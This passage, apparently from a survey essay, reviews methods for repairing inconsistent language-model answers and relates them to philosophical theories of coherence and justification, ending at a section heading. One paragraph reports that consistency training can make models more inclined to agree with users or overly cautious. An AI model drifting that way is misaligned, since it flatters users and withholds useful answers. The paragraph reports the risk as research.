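### REFLEX's flat accuracy

REFLEX, from 2023, gave a different result. Kassner and colleagues ran it on three existing sets of multiple-choice questions, and it built a graph of more than 350 statements per question on average.

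| Dataset | Questions | Consistency, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Approximate net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 | 2 more correct |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 | 5 more correct |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 | 2 fewer correct |

The solver cut the rate of violations by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters, and the number of correct answers hardly changed. Kassner and colleagues present this as a success because they wanted consistent explanations without losing accuracy.

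They also tested the solver on EntailmentBank questions with one type of rule withheld at a time. Consistency fell from 96.1% to 90.4% without the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and to 93.8% without the rules that the model had generated about the subject. The rule that helped consistency most therefore applies to any subject and doesn't indicate which of the two statements is true.

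To see what was still going wrong, Kassner and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX had answered incorrectly.

| Cause | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | 30% | REFLEX concluded that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung, because it had no rule about living with the other one. |
| False belief | 30% | The model was confident that river deltas are reservoirs. |
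| False rule | 10% | Some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, so some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. |
| Ambiguous statement | 10% | REFLEX rejected glaciers as a reservoir that could "always" provide freshwater, since glaciers will not always exist. |
| Several valid answers | 10% | Both oxygen and water can fill a beach ball. |

The shares are approximate. Kassner and colleagues say one question could have several causes, so the shares should total more than 100%, but their published figures add up to 90%.

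The two most common causes of wrong answers are hard to find by looking for contradictions. Beliefs can't contradict a missing rule, and REFLEX keeps a false belief if the model is confident in it or if the evidence against it is weak. The analysis covers only answers that were wrong after the repair, and it doesn't separate those REFLEX made wrong from those it failed to fix.

### Why the two results differ

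The kind of mistake each model made partly explains the results. BeliefBank's model mostly erred by answering "yes" to false statements. Rules that exclude one category from another are well suited to correcting this, because when a model breaks one, as BeliefBank's did with the pine, the only fix is to change a "yes" to a "no".

Exclusion had less room to improve accuracy in REFLEX, because the baseline already chose the answer option the model was most confident in. A model that wrongly affirmed three of four options could still score full marks if it was most confident in the correct one.

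BeliefBank also used rules that people had vetted, while REFLEX used rules generated by the model itself. In REFLEX, a gap in the model's knowledge, such as the one about lungs, could therefore affect the rules as well as the answers.

Kassner and colleagues used labelled questions to set the weights of both BeliefBank and REFLEX, but the questions used for BeliefBank were closer to the test questions. For REFLEX, they tuned nine settings on EntailmentBank's development questions and kept them for all three datasets. The tuning can't explain all of the gains in accuracy, because the largest, one point, was on OBQA, which they had not used for tuning.

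BeliefBank's test labels come partly from the list that also supplies its solver's rules. For each animal or plant, Kassner and colleagues labelled by hand only the statements that no other statement implied. They derived the remaining labels with the implication and exclusion rules, and called the result "silver" because the rules have exceptions. When the solver flips an answer to fit the rules, the answer therefore also tends to match the test label, even where a rule is false of that animal or plant.

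Suppose the rules include "if X is a mammal, X has fur" and one of the animals is a hairless mammal. The derived label would be that this animal has fur, so a solver that overturned the model's correct denial would get credit for an improvement. Measuring how much of BeliefBank's 16.5-point gain arose this way would require independent, hand-made labels. Later studies that reuse the derived labels have the same problem.

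### When better rules give less accurate answers

In the 2022 study ConCoRD, Mitchell and colleagues used a second model to estimate how the answers relate to one another. They compared its estimates with BeliefBank's hand-checked rules, called gold constraints. They tested two sizes of Macaw and measured consistency against the gold constraints throughout.

| Model | Relations used in the repair | F1 | Consistency |
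|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | None | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Smaller | Estimated | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Smaller | Gold | 0.862 | 0.934 |
| Larger | None | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Larger | Estimated | 0.931 | 0.947 |
| Larger | Gold | 0.905 | 0.936 |

For the smaller model, repair with the gold constraints produced more consistent answers than repair with the estimated relations, but the answers were less accurate, with an F1 five points lower.

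For the larger model, using the gold constraints gave worse results on both scores, even though the consistency score counts violations of those same constraints. This is possible because the solver also applies a penalty for changing answers, which the score does not include. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that estimating relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better than rigidly following a fixed list.

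Careful human vetting of the rules therefore does not guarantee the best result, though the gold constraints still raised F1 over the raw answers by three points for the smaller model and five for the larger. ConCoRD's estimated relations also bring in outside information. Its second model learned to recognise entailment from other data, and Mitchell and colleagues tuned the system on the same labelled facts used to set BeliefBank's weights.

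Whether entailments or contradictions help more depends on the model. When Mitchell and colleagues kept only the entailments and retuned the system, the smaller model's F1 was 0.827, slightly below the 0.831 of its raw answers. With only the contradictions, it was 0.892. The larger model scored higher with entailments alone (0.917) than with contradictions alone (0.865). Its F1 also varied from 0.892 to 0.931 depending on the choice of second model.

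Comparisons of scores are safest within a single paper. Mitchell and colleagues report an F1 of 83.1% for the smaller model's raw answers, while the original BeliefBank experiment found 69.3% for nominally the same model on almost the same questions. That gap is nearly as large as the effect of BeliefBank's solver.

ConCoRD also improved two models' answers to 6,751 questions about images. LXMERT's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6%, and ViLT's from 78.4% to 80.4%. For each question, the solver chose between the model's two most probable answers. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy to 82.4% for LXMERT and 88.2% for ViLT, so the solver achieved 30% and 20% of the possible gain. The "perfect consistency" that Mitchell and colleagues report for this test measures accuracy, because a group of questions counts as consistent only if every answer in it is correct.

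### Right flips and wrong flips

A small net change in accuracy can conceal many large changes that cancel out. If a repair corrects $r$ wrong answers and overturns $w$ correct ones among $N$, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{r-w}{N}$$

On OBQA, REFLEX went from about 370 correct answers out of 500 to about 375. Each row of the following table gives hypothetical numbers of flips that would produce that result.

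| Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers overturned | Net change | Accuracy afterwards | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +5 | 75.0% | 0% |
| 25 | 20 | +5 | 75.0% | 5% |
| 65 | 60 | +5 | 75.0% | 16% |
| 130 | 125 | +5 | 75.0% | 34% |

In the first row, the repair made no correct answers wrong. In the last, it fixed all the model's mistakes but also made a third of its correct answers wrong. The first row is also stronger evidence that the repair works. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the first row's five improvements out of five would occur about 3% of the time, while at least 65 out of 125, as in the last row, would occur about 36% of the time.

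F1 hides wrong flips in the same way. For every 100 true statements, BeliefBank's model affirmed 98, along with about 83 false ones. The solver would have reached its F1 of 85.8% either by correcting 53 of the false affirmations and leaving every true one alone, or by correcting 64 and wrongly overturning 8 true ones. Flips from denial to affirmation, like the one that labeled a rat a cat, allow further combinations.

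For yes-or-no answers, researchers could settle the matter by publishing one more number. Every flip of such an answer is either right or wrong, so if $F$ is the total number of flips,

$$w = \frac{F - N \times \text{change in accuracy}}{2}$$

If a repair flips 100 of 1,000 true/false answers and accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, then 60 flips corrected errors and 40 introduced new ones. The main results of BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX include examples of both kinds of flip but not the total number of each.

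REFLEX's accuracy score misses other wrong flips because it depends only on the few statements that represent answer options, out of more than 350 in a typical graph. If a repair turned a true supporting statement into a false one without changing the final answer, the score would stay the same, even though the false statement could then appear in the explanation.

### Repair on newer models

In their 2026 tests of pre-trained models, Richardson and colleagues found that larger models satisfied certain constraints less often than smaller ones. Repair therefore remains relevant, and two recent studies tested it on more capable systems.

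*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 390 "case files" on topics such as scheduling, access control and diagnosis. Each file gave a set of premises and several related questions. For each question, the model had to judge whether the premises entailed a statement, contradicted it or left it open. Whenever a solver found a contradiction, the model revised its answers. In tests of open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, the share of question sets without a contradiction rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Accuracy on individual questions changed little, and was sometimes slightly lower than when the models just reasoned step by step.

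This result is weaker than it may seem, because the solver had the premises in formal notation and the premises determine every correct answer. The result is partly due to the repair's design, which favors withdrawing as few earlier answers as possible. When a correct new answer conflicts with a mistaken old one, the repair therefore tends to change the new one. Another reason is that the check cannot detect every mistake. If the premises leave a statement open, a model can wrongly call it entailed without creating a contradiction.

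The share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%, so the models did not achieve consistency by answering "unknown" more often. The study reports how many answers would have to change to restore consistency, but its main results don't show how many revisions were correct.

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) showed how much the outcome of repair depends on the original answers. They asked 12 models to compare places and dates in pairs, for example which of two American states lies further east. Each answer becomes an arrow from one item to another, and a loop of arrows is a contradiction. Their repair reverses arrows until no loops are left, which puts all the items in a single order. Repairing both the east–west and north–south comparisons produces a map.

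None of the repaired maps contained contradictions. GPT-4o's map roughly resembled the United States, with some states out of place, while the map from Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, was close to a random arrangement. Before the repair, GPT-4o's answers had inconsistency scores of 0.9% for east–west comparisons and 1.9% for north–south comparisons. Qwen2-7B's scores were 73.8% and 20.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method can recover the truth when errors are sparse.

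A model that rarely contradicts itself can still be inaccurate, because its errors can follow a pattern. If a model got every east–west comparison backwards, its answers would contain no loops, and its map would be a consistent mirror image of the real one. Lin and colleagues found a milder form of this fault in many models, which made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°.

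### Training a model to obey the rules

Instead of correcting answers afterwards, researchers can train the model itself to respect the constraints. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, did this with a "semantic loss", a penalty that is large when the model's probabilities make a broken rule likely. Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and suppose the model gives the first statement a probability of $p_1$ and the second $p_2$. Treating the two as independent, the penalty is

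$$-\ln\big(1 - p_1(1-p_2)\big)$$

With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.2$, the rule holds with probability 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model more confident that a daffodil is mortal or less confident that it is a flower.

Richardson and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a rule determines about the labels. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of true-or-false combinations that the rule permits, expressed in bits. Two yes-or-no statements have four combinations, so fixing both labels takes two bits. An "if-then" rule permits three combinations and supplies 0.42 bits. The rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true permits two and supplies one bit. An "if-then" rule combined with the information that its premise is true permits only one combination, so it fixes both labels.

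Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on rules of these kinds. The table gives its scores on BeliefBank statements that they kept out of the training data. The second-to-last column is the share of statement–negation pairs in which the model gave opposite answers, and the last is the share of applicable if-then rules that its answers satisfied.

| Training | F1 | Negation consistency | If-then consistency |
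|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| If-then rules with labelled premises | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both combined | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The negation rule contains no information about whether a statement or its negation is true. Training on it alone made the model more consistent about negations but less accurate about facts. Calanzone and colleagues describe the change in F1 as a 19% gain in their text, but the scores in their table fall by about that much.

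The two versions trained with labelled premises became far more accurate. One of them had an F1 score of 0.98 on the facts, even though it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. This was possible because the F1 score covers only the original statements. Combining all the rules gave the best overall consistency but lost some of that accuracy. The same combination raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.45 to 0.73 and its negation consistency from 0.42 to 0.80.

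Training on labels without rules could also fail badly. Calanzone and colleagues used ordinary training on some of BeliefBank's labelled facts, about 90% of which were false, and Macaw learned to deny almost everything. Its F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.03, but its consistency fell only from 0.83 to 0.72. Adding the rules to training raised F1 to 0.96 and consistency to 0.99, better than ConCoRD's 0.91 on both.

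Training on rules helped less when the training facts included some of the conclusions the model would otherwise have had to infer. With a random 10% of all the labelled facts, the version trained on rules was more consistent than the ordinary one (0.93 against 0.90) but slightly less accurate (0.89 against 0.91). All these scores are averages over many statements, so they don't show how many answers training changed from right to wrong. Calanzone and colleagues assume that the rules are correct, and warn that training on incorrect ones could damage the model.

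Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose extending such training well beyond factual questions. They argue that developers should train language models to be consistent across related requests, for example so that an answer doesn't change with the user's stated opinion. They accept that a model could become consistent in useless ways, such as by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training on correct answers or human preferences, or limiting how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. Pres and colleagues regard it as an open empirical question when such training makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid.

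## Coherence theories of justification and their classic objections

Repair makes a set of answers more consistent, often without making it much more accurate. Philosophers have long disputed the more general question of whether beliefs can justify one another simply by fitting together. Coherentism, also called the coherence theory of justification, is the view that they can. A justified belief can still be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, it is one that a person properly holds, given their perspective, for the sake of believing the truth.

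The coherence theory of truth makes a stronger claim, that a statement is true because it belongs to a coherent system. If that were right, the problem of coherent but false beliefs would largely disappear. Modern coherentists typically don't make this claim. Many hold that a true belief is one that corresponds to the world, so they have to explain why coherent beliefs should be likely to do so.

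### The regress of reasons

Suppose Lucy believes she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are other beliefs, about her earlier results and how well she has prepared, and these seem to need reasons too. In *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, the philosopher van Cleve breaks this problem into four propositions. Together they imply that a justified belief rests on an endless series of other justified beliefs, so anyone who wants to avoid the series has to reject at least one of the propositions.

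| Proposition | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Some beliefs are justified. | Sceptics |
| A belief is justified only if another belief serves as a reason for it. | Foundationalists |
| Only a justified belief can serve as such a reason. | "Positists", who let reasons end in assumptions that a person or society simply makes |
| If A is a reason for B, B cannot be a reason for A, even indirectly. | Coherentists |

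Infinitists accept all four propositions and the endless series.

Rejecting the last proposition seems to permit arguing in a circle, but Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), denied that it does. In his account, coherence first justifies a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified by its place in that system. He argued that everyday justification looks like a chain because people stop at premises that nobody present questions. Entailer's chains of premises similarly stop at statements that the model strongly affirms.

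### What coherence requires beyond consistency

Unrelated beliefs can be consistent, so A. C. Ewing, an early coherentist, also required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the others. This requirement is too strict for most beliefs. Suppose that John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum the next day. These statements fit together well, but none follows from the other two. C. I. Lewis required only that each statement be more probable if the others are true.

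BonJour's standard has five parts:

1. A coherent system is logically consistent.
2. It is more coherent the less it contains improbable combinations, such as believing something while also believing that it is extremely unlikely.
3. More and stronger inferential connections between its beliefs make it more coherent.
4. Division into unconnected groups of beliefs makes it less coherent.
5. Unexplained anomalies make it less coherent.

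BonJour says little about how to combine these criteria into one judgement, for example when one system has more connections but another has fewer anomalies. The third criterion also seems to favour large systems, because they have room for more connections. To correct for this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

The consistency score for language models covers only part of this list. A model that denies that a swallow is a bird, that it is a fish and that it has feathers breaks none of the rules in the earlier example, but the three denials hardly support one another. A constraint solver accepts them as readily as it accepts beliefs that do support one another.

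Even plain consistency is a demanding standard for people. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, quotes Robert Fogelin's objection that probably no human being's beliefs meet it. He also quotes a calculation that a computer would need about twenty billion years to check every combination of truth values for 138 independent statements, even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Modern solvers can often handle larger sets, such as REFLEX's graphs of more than 350 statements, because they rule out many combinations at once.

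Keith Lehrer instead understood coherence as a relation between one belief and the rest of what a person accepts. Suppose a woman accepts that she sees a tree. A critic might object that she is hallucinating, or that she couldn't tell whether she was. In Lehrer's account, her belief coheres with the other things she accepts if they are enough to answer every such objection. Erik Olsson replied that it is hard to see how a belief can fit into a system except by making the whole system more coherent.

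Lehrer's test includes questions about the reliability of the source, which most repair systems leave out of their constraints. The rules in BeliefBank and REFLEX cover subjects such as birds and reservoirs, but not whether the model is a good judge of those subjects. The model's confidence in each answer is a rough substitute.

### The many-systems and isolation objections

The many-systems objection starts from the possibility of rival systems:

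1. If coherence is enough for justification, the beliefs in any sufficiently coherent system are justified for a person who holds it.
2. For any coherent system, there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it.
3. Beliefs that contradict one another could therefore be equally justified.
4. Since incompatible systems cannot all be true, coherence gives no guidance about which of them to believe.

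The second premise needs some care because, as BonJour pointed out, negating every belief in a coherent system doesn't automatically produce another coherent system. Coherence involves more than consistency. For example, a system in which swallows are fish could seriously rival our ordinary beliefs only if it also included beliefs about their gills, their scales and their relation to other fish, and explained why people think they see swallows fly.

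The isolation objection, which BonJour calls the input objection, applies even if there is only one coherent system:

1. Coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to one another.
2. Those relations could hold even if the beliefs had no contact with the world they describe.
3. If coherence is enough for justification, beliefs about the world could be justified without any such contact.
4. Beliefs with no contact with the world would be true only by luck, so coherence alone gives little reason to think that they are true.

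### BonJour's replies and his change of mind

To answer the isolation objection, BonJour added the Observation Requirement: a justified system of beliefs must include the belief that some kinds of "cognitively spontaneous" belief are reliable, so that these can confirm or refute its other claims. A belief is cognitively spontaneous if it occurs to a person without being inferred, as when someone glances out of a window and finds herself believing that it is raining. The reason for trusting such beliefs still comes from inside the system, which includes beliefs about how often each kind has been true.

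BonJour answered the many-systems objection by requiring that somebody actually hold the rival system and that it stay coherent over the long run as new observations come in (Hauptli, 2013, *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*). He thought this reduced an unlimited supply of rivals to the bare possibility of two or perhaps a few. He called what remained a very weak objection, since other theories of knowledge might face it too. Fogelin replied that a difficulty shared by every theory still helps the sceptic, who says that none of them succeeds.

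BonJour argued that long-run coherence is evidence of truth. Coherence is easily lost, so a system of beliefs that stays coherent and stable while it keeps receiving observations needs an explanation. He held that the best explanation is that the system's spontaneous beliefs are caused by the situations they describe, and that the system as a whole roughly matches reality. He considered a rival explanation, that the observations are accurate but the theory built on them is wrong, unlikely over the long run. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, contrasts BonJour's picture of convergence with Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which long stable periods end in revolutions.

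The argument does not transfer to a repaired set of answers. It relies on coherence being surprising without constant revision, but a solver constantly revises the answers. The solver is enough to explain why BeliefBank's answers stayed highly consistent from batch to batch, whether or not they were true. The new answers in each batch also came from the same model, not from fresh observations of animals and plants.

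Critics also doubted that the Observation Requirement connects beliefs to the world. According to *Coherentism Discomposed* (1992), the requirement is ambiguous. If people need only believe that their spontaneous beliefs are reliable, the requirement is compatible with coherentism but doesn't guarantee any input from experience. If they must actually receive such input, justification no longer depends on coherence alone.

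BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, gave up pure coherentism for this reason. He wrote that if a system's own beliefs are the only assurance that it is receiving observations, indefinitely many rival systems can contain similar beliefs. His earlier reply had assumed that people are directly aware of which beliefs they hold and when those beliefs occur. He now accepted that a coherentist can't rely on this awareness, because its authority doesn't come from coherence. *Coherentism* quotes his 1999 verdict that the theory is "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless".

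A repair system avoids one part of this difficulty because it records the model's answers. The record shows that the model affirmed "a river delta is a kind of water reservoir", but not that any fact about river deltas caused that answer.

### Foundationalism and the crossword

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs, called basic beliefs, are justified without support from other beliefs, and that the rest get at least part of their justification from these. Van Cleve uses BonJour's division of foundationalism into three grades. Strong foundationalism requires basic beliefs to be certain or immune to error. Moderate foundationalism requires only that they have enough support of their own to count as knowledge if they are true and nothing defeats that support. In weak foundationalism, they have only a little initial credibility, which coherence must then raise.

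Lewis held the weak view about memory. He thought that what a person seems to remember has some credibility for that reason alone, and that agreement with other memories can make it much more credible. He compared this to several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. How much initial credibility the memories need for agreement to have this effect is a question for probability theory.

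Van Cleve argues that coherence needs a firmer starting point than Lewis allowed. The witnesses' agreement would count for little if they testified only in a dream or a novel. Coherence also depends on generalisations. Seeing an overturned dustbin supports the belief that a skunk came in the night only for someone who knows how skunks behave, and people learn such things from remembered cases. If individual memories were not good evidence on their own, nobody would have the generalisations that make memories support one another. Van Cleve says an alternative is to let facts about memory and coherence contribute to a person's knowledge even if the person doesn't know those facts.

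The same question applies to the rules in repair systems, especially when the model itself generates them, as in REFLEX. If those rules are mistaken, an answer can appear supported when it isn't.

Susan Haack proposed "foundherentism", a middle position between foundationalism and coherentism, and explained it with a crossword. *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles* (Daoust, 2023) gives an example in which the clue for 4 across is "she's a jewel", which suggests "ruby". The second letter of 4 across is also the second letter of 3 down, where the solver has written "put", so the U fits. The clues stand for experience, and the crossing entries stand for a person's other beliefs. Neither is enough alone, because several words may fit a clue, and someone who ignored the clues could still fill the whole grid with words that cross correctly.

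Unlike ordinary foundationalism, Haack's view lets support run in both directions, so a belief can also support the beliefs that helped to justify it. BonJour found the general approach promising but doubted that it was clearly distinct from weak foundationalism. He reasoned that if coherence alone gives beliefs no support, as Haack argued, then any support they give one another must ultimately come from experience. He also thought that she had not explained how an experience, which isn't a statement, can be evidence for one. Haack replied that the main objection to his earlier theory was still that coherentism leaves no place for experience in justification.

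### Davidson on charity and triangulation

Donald Davidson tried to show that beliefs cannot be cut off from the world as the isolation objection supposes. He shared the coherentist view that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief" (quoted in Sumpter (2026), *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*). But his case against the sceptic depends on how beliefs get their content. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* does not class him as a standard coherentist, and Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, thinks he is better read as a coherentist about justification than about truth, if he is one at all.

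Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker without sharing a language with her. Suppose the speaker utters the same unfamiliar word whenever a bird lands nearby. The interpreter sees the bird too and takes the word to be about it. Davidson called this triangulation, because speaker, interpreter and bird form a triangle. The common cause of the two people's responses determines what they are talking about. The interpreter must also assume that the speaker is mostly right about such things, an assumption called the principle of charity, because otherwise it would be impossible to work out what she means. Davidson concluded that a person's simplest beliefs about the world must be largely true, because what typically causes those beliefs determines what they are about.

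Barry Stroud objected that Davidson's conclusion is too strong. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, explains Stroud's distinction between two readings of the argument. On the weaker reading, no interpreter can understand a speaker while regarding most of her beliefs as false. On the stronger reading, nobody's beliefs can be mostly false. The weaker reading does not imply the stronger, because speaker and interpreter could share false beliefs about what causes their words. Stroud thought the weaker reading was enough to block the sceptic. Sosa doubted this but was not persuaded that the stronger reading was false. Bueno, in *Davidson and Skepticism*, distinguishes three forms of scepticism and argues that Davidson's theory answers none of them.

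Sumpter applies the idea to statistics with a story about a family that follows football. Joe records every shot at the matches, and his wife Jane can understand his beliefs about them because she and Joe share a world. If she found a notebook of perfectly consistent calculations that never mentioned football, she couldn't tell what they were about. Sumpter argues that statisticians already require degrees of belief to be coherent, and that practices such as consulting experts and using data from related cases add charity and triangulation.

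Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it gives a constraint solver little help. He accepted that any particular belief or set of beliefs about the world may be false, and claimed only that a person's general picture of the world is mostly right. That claim doesn't determine whether the solver should change the answer about river deltas or one of the answers that contradict it. The argument also concerns speakers whose words are connected to things that they and others respond to. Extending it to a program trained on text would require a further argument.

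### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

Paul Thagard turned coherence into a computation that closely resembles consistency repair. His theory divides a set of statements into accepted and rejected ones. Two statements have a positive constraint between them if they fit together, for example because one explains the other. This constraint is satisfied if both are accepted or both rejected. Statements that conflict have a negative constraint, which is satisfied if exactly one is accepted. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

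Write $x_i = 1$ if statement $i$ is accepted and $x_i = -1$ if it is rejected. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 for a positive constraint and −1 for a negative one, with weight $w_{ij}$. The total satisfied weight is then

$$W = \sum_{\text{constraints}} w_{ij}\,\frac{1+s_{ij}x_ix_j}{2}$$

Reversing every label changes the sign of both $x_i$ and $x_j$, so their product stays the same and so does $W$. On this measure, every set of beliefs is exactly as coherent as its opposite. BonJour's warning that simply negating a set of beliefs may not produce an equally good rival does not hold for this measure, because joint rejection counts as much as joint acceptance.

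Thagard avoided this tie with a principle he called data priority, which gives statements that describe observations some acceptability of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classifies his theory as a form of weak foundationalism.

The swallow example shows what the principle adds. Suppose "bird" and "feathers" have a positive constraint between them, "fish" has a negative constraint with each, and all three constraints have weight 1. As before, the model affirms "fish" and "feathers" and denies "bird". The second numerical column below adds 0.1 for each label that agrees with the model's answer. The last column also requires "feathers" to be true, which an observer could establish by looking at a swallow.

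| Labels | Constraints alone | With the model's answers | With "feathers" fixed as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird with feathers, not a fish | 3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Fish without feathers, not a bird | 3 | 3.2 | excluded |
| Fish with feathers, not a bird | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The true set of beliefs and its opposite satisfy the constraints equally well. Two of the model's three answers are wrong, so together they favour the false set, which describes a featherless fish. Holding one established fact fixed selects the correct set. The model had already affirmed that fact, but its two wrong answers outweighed it.

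People usually had to draw up Thagard's networks of constraints by hand. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether language models could do it instead. They generated 76 networks of 5 to 23 statements, wrote sentences to match them, and had models classify each pair as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. The reasoning model o1-mini, from 2024, scored an average F1 of 0.90 on sparse networks, where about a fifth of the pairs were linked, and 0.69 on dense ones, where about three-quarters were. These scores measure how well the model recovered the constraints, not whether the accepted statements were true.

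One of their illustrations contains nine statements about the Netherlands, including rival claims about its capital. The most coherent sets of these statements include the false claim that The Hague is the capital, which fits well with the parliament and the prime minister being there. A slightly less coherent set correctly names Amsterdam as the capital and largest city and places the parliament and the prime minister in The Hague.

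Huntsman and Thomas suggest "hard-coding conclusively established propositions" to tie coherence to facts. They note that a constraint solver needs only a single-statement clause for this, either weighted or unbreakable. An unbreakable clause for "Amsterdam is the capital" would exclude every set they list as most coherent. But someone has to establish the proposition first, and if an unbreakable clause were false, every solution would contain the error.

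### What a constraint solver has in common with these theories

BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX all penalize changes to the model's answers. Each answer therefore has some initial weight, independent of how well it fits with the others. In this respect the systems resemble weak foundationalism more than pure coherentism.

Nicholas Rescher's 1973 method is an even closer precedent. Rescher began with "truth-candidates", statements that have something in their favour but may contradict one another. His method finds every consistent set of candidates that cannot be extended without contradiction, then chooses the most plausible set. In the river-delta case, the model's three answers allow three such sets, each leaving out one answer. REFLEX's solver likewise left out the answer with the smallest penalty, which was the only correct one.

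If the penalty for changing answers is zero, the model's answers do not constrain the solver. The rules in the original swallow example then allow three sets of labels with no violations, and all three score equally. For ten animals, each with its own copy of the three statements and four rules, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, equally good solutions, only one of which is entirely correct. The many-systems objection then applies in full, and the solver's choice would depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of its search.

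Calanzone and colleagues came close to producing coherent but false beliefs when they trained a model on the negation rule alone. The model became more consistent about negations but less accurate. The negation rule would still be satisfied if every "true" label were switched to "false" and every "false" label to "true".

Any positive penalty breaks ties between equally consistent sets in favour of the one that preserves more of the model's answers, weighted by confidence. This is useful if the answers are mostly right. Weak foundationalists, however, give perception and memory initial credibility because they regard them as sources of information about the world, whereas a repair system gives every answer some credibility simply because the model produced it. In Haack's crossword analogy, the answers are more like entries already pencilled in than like clues.

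An answer to an isolated question is closer to BonJour's idea of a spontaneous belief than an answer, such as the denial that a poodle is a dog, that BeliefBank obtained by adding stored answers as reminders.

### Whether inconsistency is a reason to drop one belief

As the river-delta case showed, we can know that a set of answers breaks a consistency rule without knowing which answer to change. Some philosophers go further and doubt that consistency gives a person any reason to change a belief.

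Daoust reconstructs an argument of this kind from Niko Kolodny. People deciding whether to believe something should consider evidence about whether it is true. The fact that two beliefs would be inconsistent is not evidence for or against either one. It is like an offer of money to believe that Donald is smart, which has no bearing on how smart he is. Even that comparison may be generous, since money is valuable and consistent beliefs aren't always. Kolodny also argued that a person who already has conclusive evidence learns nothing more from the thought that ignoring it would be irrational. Treating this thought as a further reason would count the evidence twice. Daoust quotes Kolodny's remark that formal coherence "may as soon lead one away from, as toward, the true".

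Alex Worsnip accepts that inconsistency isn't evidence about either belief but thinks consistency still has a place in deliberation. A person first identifies the options open to her, then weighs the reasons for each. Worsnip holds that consistency matters at the first step, where it rules out contradictory combinations. A solver with unbreakable rules works in much the same way. It excludes the combinations that break the rules, then uses the penalties for changing answers to choose among the rest. On this view, the demand for consistency is a reason to change something, but what to change depends entirely on the evidence behind the answers.

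Daoust questions the sharp line that both philosophers draw between consistency and evidence. Someone checking a crossword is right to prefer "ruby" partly because it fits 3 down, so how well beliefs fit together may help determine what the evidence supports. He compares coherence to political ideals. Equality alone is compatible with everyone being equally poor, and security alone is compatible with slavery, but that does not show that either ideal is worthless in combination with others. He claims that Kolodny's argument works only if coherence is irrelevant to justification, which many theories of justification deny. He does not defend Haack's theory itself.

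A critic could reply that the crossing letters are just more evidence. Either way, the U in "put" favours "ruby" only to the extent that "put" is well supported by its own clue. REFLEX's two premises about river deltas had no such independent support, since the model was the only source for either.

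## Whether agreement among beliefs makes them more likely to be true

Coherentists need coherence among beliefs to be some evidence that they are true. Since the 1990s, philosophers have used probability theory to test whether it is. They call a measure of coherence truth-conducive if sets of beliefs that score higher on it are also more likely to be true. No measure is truth-conducive in general. Agreement can still be strong evidence if each source is somewhat credible on its own and the sources do not share their errors. A single language model's answers may well be credible enough individually, but they tend to share errors.

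### Why a more coherent set can be less probable

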